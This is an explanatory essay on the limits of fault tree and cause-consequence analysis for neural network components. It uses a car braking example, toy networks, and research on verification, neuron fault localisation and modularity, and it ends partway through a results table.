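# Why fault trees and cause-consequence diagrams do not carry over directly to neural networks

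## How fault trees and cause-consequence diagrams work, and what they assume

Engineers use fault tree analysis to find out how a system could fail dangerously, and how often. The analyst picks one unwanted event, such as a reactor losing its cooling water, and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. In a cause-consequence diagram, the analyst also works forward from the event to what may happen next, depending on whether later safeguards work. Engineers in the nuclear, aerospace, rail and car industries use fault trees in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

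Fault trees and cause-consequence diagrams were developed for hardware such as valves, relays and pumps. Many newer systems also contain a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A car may use one to spot pedestrians. Nobody designs the inside of such a network piece by piece, and safety engineers disagree about how much of the older analysis still applies to it. Their disagreement is about what an analyst has to know before drawing either diagram.

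Kabir, in *An overview of Fault Tree Analysis and its application*, credits H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories with inventing the fault tree in 1961, during work on the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. In *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues report that the Minuteman analysts drew only three trees, one for each way the missile could launch or ignite by mistake, and that these led them to examine the whole weapon.

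*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) as the first large-scale use of fault trees together with event trees, which branch forward from a starting event. The study estimated the risk to the public from American nuclear power plants. About 50 plants were running at the time, and none had had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so the team had to estimate the risk from the failures of parts. The work took 60 people, three years and about four million dollars. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts how critics attacked the data and the risk comparisons so fiercely that the NRC partly rejected the study in 1979. The study's reputation recovered because it had identified weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident.

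### Building the tree

A car with automatic emergency braking might have two channels for detecting pedestrians, one using a camera and the other using radar. If either channel detects a pedestrian, the brake controller triggers the brakes. This example uses illustrative round numbers for the probability of failure per demand, where a demand is an occasion when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the car should brake. Each channel misses the pedestrian once in 1,000 demands, and the controller and the brakes each fail once in a million.

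The unwanted event at the root of the tree is the top event, here "the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path". Vesely and colleagues tell the analyst to descend from it one step at a time, looking only for immediate causes. It is tempting to jump straight from "the car does not brake" to "the sensors saw nobody", but an analyst who does so loses the case in which the sensors worked and the controller did not. Taken slowly, the descent goes like this:

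- The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path. This happens if
  - the brakes receive an order and do not act on it (B), or
  - no order reaches the brakes, which happens if
    - the controller receives a detection and issues no order (K), or
    - no detection reaches the controller, which happens if
      - the camera channel misses the pedestrian (C), and
      - the radar channel misses the pedestrian (R).

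The words "or" and "and" stand for the two basic gates of a fault tree. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. The four lettered items are basic events, which are failures that the analyst assigns probabilities to and does not break down further. The analyst chooses how much detail to include, and could split the camera channel into lens, cable, processor and software. For an analyst who wants a numerical result, Vesely and colleagues advise stopping at a level for which failure data exist.

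The next job is to find the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic events that together cause the top event. Kabir describes a simple procedure, known as MOCUS, that works on a table. The analyst writes the top event in the first row, then replaces each OR gate by its inputs, one to a row, and each AND gate by its inputs side by side in the same row, until only basic events are left. For the car, the first OR gate gives two rows, B and "no order". The second of these splits into K and "no detection", and "no detection" becomes C and R side by side. That leaves three minimal cut sets: {B}, {K} and {C, R}. In Boolean notation, with + for "or" and · for "and", the top event T is

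T = B + K + C·R

In a bigger tree, some rows are redundant. Suppose both sensor channels drew their power through one fuse, F. "No detection" would then be (C + F)·(R + F), which multiplies out to C·R + C·F + F·R + F·F. The last term equals F, and the two middle terms add nothing because F alone causes "no detection", so the expression reduces to C·R + F. The fuse is now a cut set on its own, and if it blew on 1 demand in 100,000, it would contribute more to the probability of failure than everything else in the car.

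Without the fuse, the analyst gets the total by multiplying the probabilities inside each cut set and then adding up the cut sets.

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability per demand |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail | given | 1 in a million |
| Controller fails | given | 1 in a million |
| Camera and radar both miss | 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Car does not brake | sum | about 3 in a million |

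The sum is approximate because it double-counts the very rare demands on which two cut sets occur together. Vesely and colleagues call this the rare event approximation. They say that it always overestimates the probability of failure, by about ten percent or less when the total is below 0.1. For the car, the overcount is about 3 in a trillion. Over 10,000 demands, the car has about a 3 percent chance of failing to brake at least once.

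A designer can also use the breakdown to decide what to improve. Each cut set contributes a third of the total, so halving the camera's miss rate lowers the total only to 2.5 in a million. Adding a second, independent controller would lower it to about 2 in a million.

### Following the event forward

A fault tree stops at the top event. An event tree starts from an event and branches forward, usually with a success branch and a failure branch for each safeguard in turn, until every path ends in an outcome. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it.

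Dan Nielsen, an engineer at the Danish nuclear research establishment Risø, combined the two directions in one diagram in *The Cause/Consequence Diagram Method as a Basis for Quantitative Accident Analysis* (1971). Nielsen observed that an analyst who picks an arbitrary cause, such as a valve closing by accident, and tries to trace everything that might follow will soon have too many possibilities to handle. But many different causes lead to the same intermediate event, and their paths are identical from there. Nielsen called this the critical event and put it at the centre of the diagram. An ordinary fault tree on one side shows its causes. On the other side is a sequence of boxes, each with yes and no exits for whether a safeguard has worked. The "no" exit is a well-defined failure, so the analyst can attach another fault tree to it. Another symbol marks delays, since a safeguard that comes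 too late may be as bad as none.

Nielsen's worked example is a pair of pumps, one running and one on standby. The critical event is that the first pump stops delivering. An operator then has to notice the loss on a pressure gauge and switch over, and the second pump has to start and keep running. Nielsen attaches one fault tree to "the second pump cannot start" and another to "the second pump stops". Both pumps use the same electricity supply, so losing it would stop both at once. He therefore removes that loss from the diagram and treats it separately. *A Cause-Consequence Chart of a Redundant Protection System*, by Nielsen, Platz and Runge, later applied the method to the core spray system of a nuclear plant and took into account how often the operators test the system's components.

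In the braking example, the critical event is "the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path", with the fault tree above behind it and a probability of 3 in a million per demand. The first box after it asks whether the driver brakes in time. Suppose the driver fails to do so 1 time in 10. The second box asks whether the pedestrian steps back in time, and suppose the answer is no half the time. The path that runs through both "no" exits ends in a collision, with the probability

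3/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1.5 in 10 million per demand.

The other paths end in a late stop by the driver (2.7 in a million) or a near miss (1.5 in 10 million).

This calculation contains a mistake that is easy to make. In a third of the cases behind the critical event, the brakes themselves have failed, so it makes no difference whether the driver presses the pedal. Those cases contribute 1/1,000,000 × 1/2, or 5 in 10 million. The other two thirds contribute 2/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 10 million. The right answer is 6 in 10 million, four times the first figure. Treating the power supply separately, as Nielsen does, guards against the same kind of error.

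Vesely and colleagues call fault tree analysis deductive because the analyst reasons from a failure of the whole system back to its causes. They call event tree analysis inductive because the analyst reasons forward from a fault to its effects. They also give the general meaning of induction, which is drawing a general conclusion from individual cases. The two senses are easy to confuse when discussing neural networks. A network that learns from examples what pedestrians look like is doing something close to induction in the general sense, while an engineer who asks what happens to the car if the camera fails is using induction in the engineering sense.

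### What the analyst has to know

The arithmetic is easy once you have the right inputs, but getting them is most of the difficulty. The braking example implicitly used six such inputs.

1. Tasks that someone can specify. Before building the tree, the analyst split the job of stopping for pedestrians into finding the pedestrian, deciding to stop and applying the brakes. Engineers call this functional decomposition: breaking what a system must do into smaller tasks, each of which they can specify. EUROCONTROL's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Guidance Material* (2005), written for air traffic systems, lists a functional description among the things an analyst may need beforehand. Without one, event C has no clear meaning. The camera channel "misses" a pedestrian only relative to some statement of whom it should report, at what distance and how soon. The first rule that Vesely and colleagues give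 for writing an event into a tree is to state precisely what the fault is and when it occurs.

2. Separable parts. The tree has one event for the camera channel and another for the controller because the car contains two such things, with a defined connection between them. This is structural decomposition. Vesely and colleagues define a system as an interacting collection of discrete elements and insist that the analyst be able to identify each of them. They contrast the plumbing of a house, which passes this test, with the levels of Dante's Inferno, which do not. They also warn that parts can interact in ways nobody would guess from looking at them singly.

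3. An allocation of tasks to parts. It is possible to have a list of tasks and a list of parts and still not know which part does what. In the car, deciding to stop belongs to the controller, so when a detection arrives and no order follows, the analyst can enter the failure as K. EUROCONTROL also uses the tree in the opposite direction, to share out a safety target among the parts of a design. A designer who must keep failures to brake below 3 in a million could allow 1 in a million to each cut set. The camera and the radar would then each have to meet 1 in 1,000, provided they fail independently.

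4. Part failures that the analyst can recognise and put a number on. Vesely and colleagues show how much hangs on this with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If the system fails only when both amplifiers do, the answer is 1 in a million, by the same multiplication as for the camera and the radar. But amplifiers fail in different ways. Experience in their example puts 90 percent of failures down to an open circuit, which the other amplifier can cover, and 5 percent to a short circuit, which brings down the pair. The last 5 percent is a mixture that a careful analyst also counts as fatal. Single failures alone then disable the system with a probability of 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times the first answer. An analyst can do this correction only with a list of failure modes and a record of how often each occurs. The record may come from reliability predictions,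 tests or experience in the field. For hardware there is usually also a rated limit, such as the pressure a tank should withstand, which separates a defective part from a sound one in conditions it was never built for. The line is harder to draw for a camera channel that overlooks a pedestrian with nothing broken, because of a dark coat at dusk. Engineers call a circumstance of that kind, which brings out a weakness in an intact system, a triggering condition.

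5. Known dependences. The step from two failures at 1 in 1,000 to one at 1 in a million holds only if a miss by the camera makes a miss by the radar no more likely. In the extreme case, where the radar misses every pedestrian that the camera misses, the product is simply 1 in 1,000, and the car's total goes from 3 in a million to about 1,002 in a million. EUROCONTROL calls the independence of basic events a "necessary condition" for evaluating a tree correctly. A dependence does no harm once the analyst knows of it, as the fuse and the driver's pedal showed. Trouble comes from the unknown ones, including common-cause failures, in which several parts fail from one shared cause. Wellock describes a dispute around 1970 over how often a reactor would fail to shut down when it should. General Electric put the chance of such an accident at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Government staff put the unreliability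 of the shutdown system at about 1 in 1,000, and one consultant who arrived at a similar figure had allowed for causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect common to all the relays. A defect of that kind had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor. Vesely and colleagues are frank about the consequence. Where every cut set contains two or more events, they regard the calculated total as useful for comparing designs and unreliable as an absolute figure if dependences are significant.

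6. An unwanted event that the analyst can define. Vesely and colleagues prefer to analyse failure because people agree on it more readily than on success. Buyers may argue about whether an aircraft is good enough, but not about whether it has crashed. The definition still takes care. If the top event is too broad the tree becomes unmanageable, and if it is too narrow the tree leaves out much of what matters. "The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path" works only after someone has settled what counts as the path and how late is too late. It also leaves out the opposite error, in which the car brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind runs into it. That event needs a tree of its own. A cause-consequence diagram needs the same precision for the critical event and for each yes/no question after it.

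Even ordinary machines meet these requirements only to a degree. Vesely and colleagues say that a fault tree covers only the failures its author judged credible. They distrust failure probabilities such as 1 in 10 quadrillion, because a system with a figure like that will fail in some way the analyst left out. The *Reactor Safety Study* had incomplete data and still proved useful. So a learned component can fall short on one of the six requirements without ruling the method out, depending on which requirement it is and how far short the component falls.

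### Inside the camera channel

So far we have treated the camera channel as a single component with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. In a modern car, much of that component is likely to be a neural network.

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The input is a list of numbers, in this case the brightness and colour of every pixel in an image. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. A unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where training sets the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the constant b. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network for processing images typically has millions of weights.

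Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out random. Engineers then run the network on a large collection of images in which people have already marked the pedestrians, and measure the gap between its output and the marks with a single number, the loss L. For every weight w they compute how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and they shift the weight a small step the other way:

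new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. After many repetitions on different images, the loss is small. The engineers then usually fix the weights and test the network on images they kept out of training.

Engineers train a perception network to report what is in a scene. For each camera image, it typically produces a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1. Ordinary software then passes on the boxes whose scores exceed a threshold. When the network misses a pedestrian, it either gave the pedestrian's box too low a score or produced no box at all. This can happen even when the processor does every multiplication correctly and the weights are exactly the ones that training produced.

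An engineer can read the value of any weight in a neural network, but has no equivalent of the drawing of a pump that shows what each part is for and how it can break. Jackson and colleagues cite this opacity as one reason they think classical risk assessment, which assumes that analysts can identify failure modes in advance, fits AI systems poorly unless adapted. They are thinking mainly of large language models, which work in far more open-ended settings than a camera that detects pedestrians.

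## The case that a trained network has no parts to analyse

Some safety engineers think an analyst can follow the camera branch of the braking tree only as far as the neural network. Engineers have drawn fault trees for software since the early 1980s, so the objection is not simply that the network is software.

### Working backward through a program

*Analyzing Software Safety* (Leveson and Harvey, 1983) described software fault tree analysis as a way to check whether a design is safe. The analyst takes a dangerous output as the top event and works back through the program, asking at each statement what must have been true beforehand for that output to follow. *Building safe software* (Leveson, 1986) gives a template for each common kind of statement. In the template for an if-then-else, either the condition was true and the "then" part caused the event, or the condition was false and the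 "else" part did.

NASA's *Software Fault Tree Analysis*, a handbook page for safety engineers, works through a few lines of code with three whole numbers, B, X and Z. While B is greater than X, a loop subtracts 1 from B and adds 10 to Z. The program then outputs Z if it is large enough. Suppose an output above 100 is dangerous. The output statement does not change Z, so Z was already above 100 when the loop ended. If the loop ran at all, it ran B − X times and added 10 each time. By this route, then, the danger arises when B starts out greater than X and

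Z + 10·(B − X) > 100.

Starting values of Z = 20, X = 3 and B = 12 give 110, which is dangerous. A programmer who knows this can put a check just before the loop. (A shorter branch covers the case where the loop never runs and Z was too high from the start.)

Leveson describes two ways a branch can end. Sometimes the analyst reaches a contradiction, such as a counter that starts at zero but would have to start at its maximum, which proves that the code cannot cause the event by that route. Otherwise the branch leads to an input from outside the program, such as a sensor reading, and the designer has to guard against that input.

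The method has had modest success. NASA reports that it uncovered a hazard that could have destroyed the FIREWHEEL spacecraft, in about 1,200 lines of code that engineers had already tested extensively. Analysts also applied it to about 6,000 lines of shutdown software for a Canadian nuclear plant. They found no errors, but they added run-time checks. The work took three person-months, while full verification of the same code took 30 person-years. NASA warns that the effort will probably not stay so low for larger programs.

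Software fault trees lack the failure probabilities of the hardware version. Leveson doubted that it made sense to calculate the probabilities of minimal cut sets for software, and some engineers conclude that learned components fail much as any software does. A software fault tree can still show the logic of a failure, because every statement in the program has a known effect on a quantity that stands for something. If Z is a valve setting, for example, the inequality above describes that setting.

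### Extending the camera branch

In the braking example, event C was "the camera channel misses the pedestrian". An analyst who wants more detail can begin in the usual way:

- The camera channel misses the pedestrian (C). This happens if
  - the lens, the cable or the processor fails, or
  - the software around the network loses a detection, or
  - the network gives the pedestrian's box too low a score, or produces no box at all.

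The hardware failures lead to ordinary fault trees, and the surrounding software to trees of Leveson's kind. For the network, the analyst follows the rule in the *Fault Tree Handbook* and looks for the immediate cause. The score was too low because the weighted sum in the last layer was too low. That sum may have 500 terms. Perhaps some positive terms were too small, some negative ones were too negative, or both. The weights are the ones that training produced, so the analyst turns to the 500 outputs of the previous layer and looks for the immediate cause of each. Several layers further back, the tree reaches the pixels, with entries such as "this pixel had a brightness of 0.31". The analyst has found no event along the way that could be called a failure.

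One objection is that the fault tree templates should apply to networks too. NASA says that software fault trees work for any programming language with well-defined semantics, and a network's arithmetic is well defined. For example, a unit that turns negative values into zero is an if statement that passes on the sum if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise.

It is worth trying this on a network small enough to do by hand. Write r(z) for the larger of 0 and z. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two units. Unit P computes r(x₁ + x₂) and unit Q computes r(x₁ + x₂ − t). The output is

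a·r(x₁ + x₂) + b·r(x₁ + x₂ − t)

and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes". The network should answer "yes" when exactly one input is 1 and "no" when both are 0 or both are 1. Suppose training ended with a = 1, b = −1.2 and t = 1. The input (1,0) gives 1, which is right. The input (1,1) gives 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, which is also a "yes", and wrong.

The analysis works backward from "yes", with s standing for x₁ + x₂. If s is zero or less, the output is 0, which contradicts "yes". If s is between 0 and 1, only P is active and the output is s, so s must be above 0.5. If s is above 1, both units are active and the output is s − 1.2·(s − 1), or 1.2 − 0.2·s, which is above 0.5 as long as s is below 3.5. The network answers "yes" whenever s is between 0.5 and 3.5. The input (1,1) has s = 2, so the analysis has found the error.

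So backward reasoning through a network is possible, but it can take a great deal of computation. Every unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, though many of those cannot occur. Clever search avoids most of this computation. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales and other organisations, describes a method called Reluplex that has handled networks of moderate size. Researchers used it on a network that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and proved, among other things, that the network never gives a strong alert when the other aircraft is far above or below.

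For the collision-avoidance network, as for the toy one, people can state the hazard in terms of the inputs, because "far above or below" is a condition on numbers that the network receives. Delseny and colleagues point out that the method covers only properties expressible as linear combinations of variables. For the camera, backward analysis would at best produce an enormous set of inequalities about pixel brightness, describing every image on which the network reports no pedestrian. To find the dangerous images among them, the analyst would need a second set of inequalities describing every image that contains a pedestrian, and nobody can write that set.

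### Saying what a pedestrian is

Delseny and colleagues use dictionary definitions to show why a requirement about pedestrians is hard to make precise. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. Changing the requirement to "person" includes them, but the dictionary explains "person" by "human", and the chain of definitions never reaches a term that needs no further explanation. They acknowledge that any non-mathematical definition has this problem. It is more serious in the areas where engineers turn to machine learning because of what they call a semantic gap between the requirement, which is about humans, and the system's input, which is an image.

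Part of the gap can be closed from above. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers a complete specification of correct outputs infeasible for all but the most trivial applications, and proposes a kind of contract instead. For every input i that meets a set of assumptions A, the output M(i) must meet a set of guarantees G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

For the car, the guarantees would specify which characteristics define a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden a pedestrian can be before the network may miss them, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate. Engineers can write down much of this, which is enough to give event C a usable meaning.

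It does not help with anything below C, where the analyst needs to split the requirement into smaller ones. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, expects developers to refine high-level requirements into an architecture and low-level requirements precise enough for a programmer to write the code from them alone. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a requirement met by a neural network generally cannot be refined this way. If engineers could divide pedestrian detection into subproblems, they could program the solutions by hand and would not need a network. They tried this in computer vision for decades, and networks then outperformed the results. Aravantinos and Diehl attribute the difficulty of refinement to the tasks people use networks for, not to networks as such.

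The argument is a little hasty, because an engineer might divide a task and still need a learned component for each piece, which raises the same question about each smaller network. But it seems right for a single large network trained on the whole task. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest replacing the architecture and low-level requirements with the training data, the layout of the network and the training settings, because the training software needs these to produce the network. Delseny and colleagues similarly treat the dataset as part of the specification. This is a reasonable way to keep records, but an image with a box drawn around a person specifies a task only for the network as a whole, not for any particular unit within it.

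### Three repairs for one error

Without assigned tasks, it is hard to say where in a network an error is. The toy network gives the wrong answer for (1,1), and an engineer can correct that answer by changing any one of the network's three numbers.

| Settings | Output for (1,0) or (0,1) | Output for (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = −1.2, t = 1 (as trained) | 1, yes | 0.8, yes (wrong) |
| b changed to −2 | 1, yes | 0, no |
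| a changed to 0.6 | 0.6, yes | 0, no |
| t changed to 0.7 | 0.64, yes | 0.44, no |
| b changed to −2 and t to 0.7 | 0.4, no (wrong) | −0.6, no |

The input (0,0) gives 0 in every row. Changing any one of a, b or t fixes the error, so a successful repair does not show which number was faulty. Counting only outputs above 0.9 as "yes" also fixes it, without changing the network.

Ordinary bugs can also have several fixes, but in a conventional program the low-level requirements determine which part is at fault. If the design specifies that a function returns a distance in metres and it returns feet, that function is at fault, even though a change somewhere else could hide the problem. Someone could assign fault in the toy network the same way, by requiring P to output the sum, with weight 1, and Q to cancel it completely when both inputs are 1. Then b is wrong and should be −2. But training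 involved no such requirements. It adjusted the three numbers together to reduce a single measure of error.

This is also a point about networks in particular, and not about everything that learns from data. Delseny and colleagues compare them with decision trees, which training also produces. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests on its features, and the white paper says that these tests can serve as a complete set of low-level requirements for the software. An engineer can read off the test that sent an input the wrong way. (This is of most use when the features mean something to a person, which single pixels do not.)

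The last row of the table shows a different difficulty, because two changes that each repair the network on their own break it when an engineer makes both. A fault tree built from AND and OR gates cannot behave like this, since adding a failure never prevents the top event and repairing a part never causes it. In the toy network, whether −2 is a good value for b depends on t.

Choosing better basic events does not solve this problem. With t at 1, the network is wrong on (1,1) whenever 2a + b is above 0.5. If b is −1.4, the error remains when a is 1 but disappears when a is 0.9. The events "a is too high" and "b is not negative enough" therefore have no meaning separately, and the only accurate description of the cause is the inequality, which restates the top event. An analyst could divide the possible weights into ranges and approximate the inequality with gates, but those events would have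 no useful probabilities because the weights are fixed after training, with b at −1.2 on every demand. Only the input varies, so the failure rate depends on how often (1,1) occurs.

Delseny and colleagues observe that a fault tree can estimate the probability of a very rare event only because the analyst makes assumptions about how component failures spread through the system. In a neural network, the analyst knows exactly how a failure would spread, because the computation is arithmetic, but has no component failure to start from.

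Cause-consequence diagrams have the same problem. In Nielsen's diagram, every "no" exit is a failure with a definite meaning. A network's score of 0.49 for a pedestrian becomes a "no" only because downstream software applies a threshold of 0.5. The units inside the network pass on quantities, and a slightly low value may matter a great deal for one image and not at all for another.

### Where the error came from

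If nothing in the toy network is broken, the cause of its mistake must lie in its training. Suppose the engineers trained it only on (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), keeping t fixed at 1. Unit Q outputs zero for all three inputs, so b has no effect on the loss and training leaves b at its random initial value. With a at 1, the loss on the training data is exactly zero. The network makes its mistake because an example was missing from that data.

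The engineers now add (1,1) and run one training step on it, this time allowing t to change too. They use squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.04. The step changes a to 0.872, b to −1.264 and t to about 0.923. The output for (1,1) drops to about 0.38, and every answer is right. None of the three changes would have been enough on its own, and the engineers corrected the error without locating it.

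Burton describes such failures as a causal chain. Limitations in the training data or the architecture produce an insufficiency in the model, a triggering condition in the input exposes it, and the model gives a wrong output. If later processing does not compensate, the system may do something unsafe. Burton separates this chain from hardware and software faults in the computer that runs the model, which existing standards already cover. He uses the chain to reason both from causes to effects and from effects to causes. But his examples of deductive analysis start from particular failures that testing has already found, whereas in a classical fault tree the analyst is supposed to work out the failures before any of them happen.

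Delseny and colleagues tried to predict how faults introduced during the development of a learned component would affect system safety. They went through the development step by step, looking for places where a person could introduce a fault. By "fault" they meant a human action or choice, since a learned component will generally make some errors however well people build it. One of their examples is a developer who starts training with every weight at zero. The units in a layer then all receive the same corrections and never come to differ. This mistake is easy to understand, and easy to notice because the network learns almost nothing. In general, though, they found the consequences for system safety "intractable in practice" and blamed the opacity and complexity of training. They instead examined how each choice affects intermediate properties such as robustness, the ability to cope with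 abnormal or slightly altered inputs.

This was one working group's experience and not a proof, but it carries some weight. The members were certification specialists from the aircraft, rail and car industries who knew the classical methods well and had a professional interest in succeeding. They had also chosen an easy case, in which training is finished before the system goes into service.

More recent work still starts from the same difficulty. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) lists dependence on data, limited explainability, probabilistic behaviour and adaptation among the characteristics that challenge traditional assurance methods. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) identify gaps that engineers would have to close before autonomous AI systems could match the integrity of conventional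 safety-critical ones. They trace these gaps to the causes of uncertainty in the assurance argument and propose extending the conventional approaches. They suggest that the extensions, combined in one framework, may help to reduce the gaps.

### Counting failures neuron by neuron

Researchers have also tried treating individual units, or neurons, as parts that can fail. Two attempts from the late 2010s come closest to providing what a fault tree would need.

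El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, asked how many neurons a network can lose before its output is too far off. They had in mind chips on which each neuron is a separate piece of hardware, and they assumed that neurons fail independently. A failed neuron either stops, which counts as an output of zero, or sends arbitrary values. For a network with one layer of neurons, each with an output between 0 and 1, the number that can stop without harm is at most

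(ε − ε′) / w

where ε is the largest error the user will accept, ε′ is the largest error of the intact network, and w is the largest weight between a neuron and the output. The reasoning is short. A neuron that stops removes at most 1·w from the output, and the intact network has ε − ε′ to spare. If the user accepts an error of 0.1, the intact network is never off by more than 0.02, and the largest weight is 0.01, then any eight neurons can stop. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that the bound is tight, by considering the case in which the neurons with the largest weights stop on an input where they matter most. With arbitrary values the outlook is worse. Unless something limits the size of the signals, a single bad neuron can ruin the result.

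One could build a fault tree on this, with dead neurons as the basic events and failure rates from the chip manufacturer. The top event could occur only if more than eight neurons died. The tree might be useful for that kind of chip, though crude, since El Mhamdi and Guerraoui stress that neuron failures, unlike those of computers in a network, do not all have the same effect. But it would cover only hardware failures. The formula takes ε′ as given, so using it means assuming that the intact network is nearly right on every possible input. The engineer does not know whether that is true for a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. The toy network gives the wrong answer for (1,1) even though no neurons have failed.

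*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) looks for neurons responsible for a network's wrong answers when the hardware is sound. It adapts a debugging technique that runs many tests and ranks the lines of a program by how closely their use matches the pattern of failed tests. For each neuron, DeepFault counts how often it was active and how often inactive when the network was right and when it was wrong. Three standard formulas each turn these four counts into a suspiciousness score. The Tarantula formula is f/(f + g), where f is the share of wrong answers on which the neuron was active and g is the share of right answers on which it was active. The tool then alters correctly classified images to excite the most suspicious neurons.

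Eniser and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They report that it identified suspicious neurons effectively. The altered images looked much like the originals and were highly adversarial, meaning they tended to make the network make mistakes, so the method is a useful source of hard test cases.

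The toy network shows that a high score does not identify the cause of an error. Its one wrong answer is on (1,1), when both units are active. P is also active on two of the three inputs with right answers, so its score is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Q is active on none of them and scores 1, the maximum. The other two formulas also rank Q first. Yet Q moves the output towards the right answer, from 2 down to 0.8, and the error would be larger without it. Changing b to strengthen Q's effect would fix the error, but so would changing a, which belongs to P, so the fix through b does not justify ranking Q first.

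Eniser and colleagues use their ranking to select a group of suspect neurons. They write that finding a single defective neuron has "limited value" because the output depends on the combined effect of many. To make a fault tree from such a group, an analyst would need to know what each neuron was supposed to do, which combinations of failures produce a miss, and how often each failure occurs. The scores behind the ranking contain none of this information, and they can change when the tester chooses different images.

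All of these difficulties come from the way people make networks. Nobody assigned tasks to the units, so nobody can say that a unit has failed at its task. The units may still do something identifiable. Aravantinos and Diehl themselves write that networks beat hand-built computer vision because they learn "more relevant decompositions" of the problem. If they are right, a trained network contains a division of labour that no engineer designed, and researchers who look for modules inside networks are trying to find it.

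## The case that parts can be found or built in

Many researchers see the missing decomposition as a gap in knowledge or in design. Some think that training already produces parts with distinct functions inside a network, but that nobody has mapped them yet. Others think that networks lack parts because engineers don't try to create them, and that training or arranging networks differently could produce them.

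A part helps a safety analyst only if it can go into a fault tree. One of the six requirements, an unwanted event that the analyst can define, concerns the car and is unchanged. The other five lead to four questions about any proposed part. Can someone specify its task? Can an engineer recognise a failure at that task? Can anyone give that failure a probability? Is there proof that the list of parts and connections is complete?

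### Functions that no single neuron carries

Suppose two neurons carry two quantities, a and b. The first neuron outputs a + b and the second outputs a − b. Later layers can recover both quantities, because half the sum of the outputs is a and half their difference is b. Each output depends on both quantities, so switching off the first neuron spoils both. But an engineer can subtract a from each output, which leaves b and −b. The later layers then get zero for a and still recover b correctly. The network therefore has two separate parts, each of which is a direction in the space of the two outputs and not a single neuron.

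Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels of modularity. At the unit level, two functions use different neurons. At the orthogonal level, they separate after a rotation, as a and b do. At the linear level, they separate only after a transformation that may also stretch and skew. The test for each level is double dissociation, which comes from the study of brain damage. Removing one part harms function A and spares B, and removing another part does the reverse. They score this with an index equal to the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative. If the intended losses are 60 and 50 percentage points and the unintended ones are 10 and 5, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

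They applied the test to small recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step. The networks had 256 neurons and were trained on 11 tasks. One pair of tasks was pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, the index was 0.00 for neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear transformation. An analyst who looked only at neurons would have wrongly concluded that these networks had no separable functions.

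An index of 0.47 is still far below the separation between a camera and a radar, where unplugging one does not affect the other. For large image and language models, Saha and colleagues checked whether images close together in the "style" part of a network share a style, and likewise for content, but they did not remove anything. In one image model, neighbours in the style part shared a style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content part did. The ratio was only 1.1 when they sorted individual neurons into two groups. This is good evidence that the information is separable, but it does not show whether removing the content part would take away the network's ability to process content and nothing else. They also found that the part of each network that belongs to neither function can hold information that the tasks use.

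### One subnetwork for each answer

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, give a formal definition of when a classifier has parts. They look at inputs near the decision boundary, where a tiny change would flip the network's answer, because a decomposition is most likely to go wrong there. A network F counts as decomposable if someone can split it into components that meet three conditions:

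- Near the boundary, the components together disagree with F on at most a share ε of inputs.
- For any two components, the units that both use make up at most a share γ of the units that either uses.
- Each component is smaller than F by at least a share η.

Nobody can compute an input's exact distance to the decision boundary, so the test uses the gap between the highest and second-highest scores instead. It covers the fifth of inputs where this gap is smallest. The parameters are ε = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.3.

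The method makes one copy of the network for each class, and each copy answers a yes/no question, such as "is this text about a company?". It then learns which half of the units to switch off in each copy, using inputs close to the decision boundary and leaving the weights unchanged. To classify a new input, it runs every copy and picks the class with the highest score. The language model was a small version of BERT, and the image models were ResNet-34 and DeiT-small.

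| Network and task | Disagreement near the boundary (limit 0.1) | Largest overlap (limit 0.5) | Decomposable |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry | 0.05 | 0.36 | yes |
| BERT, 4 kinds of news story | 0.21 | 0.40 | no |
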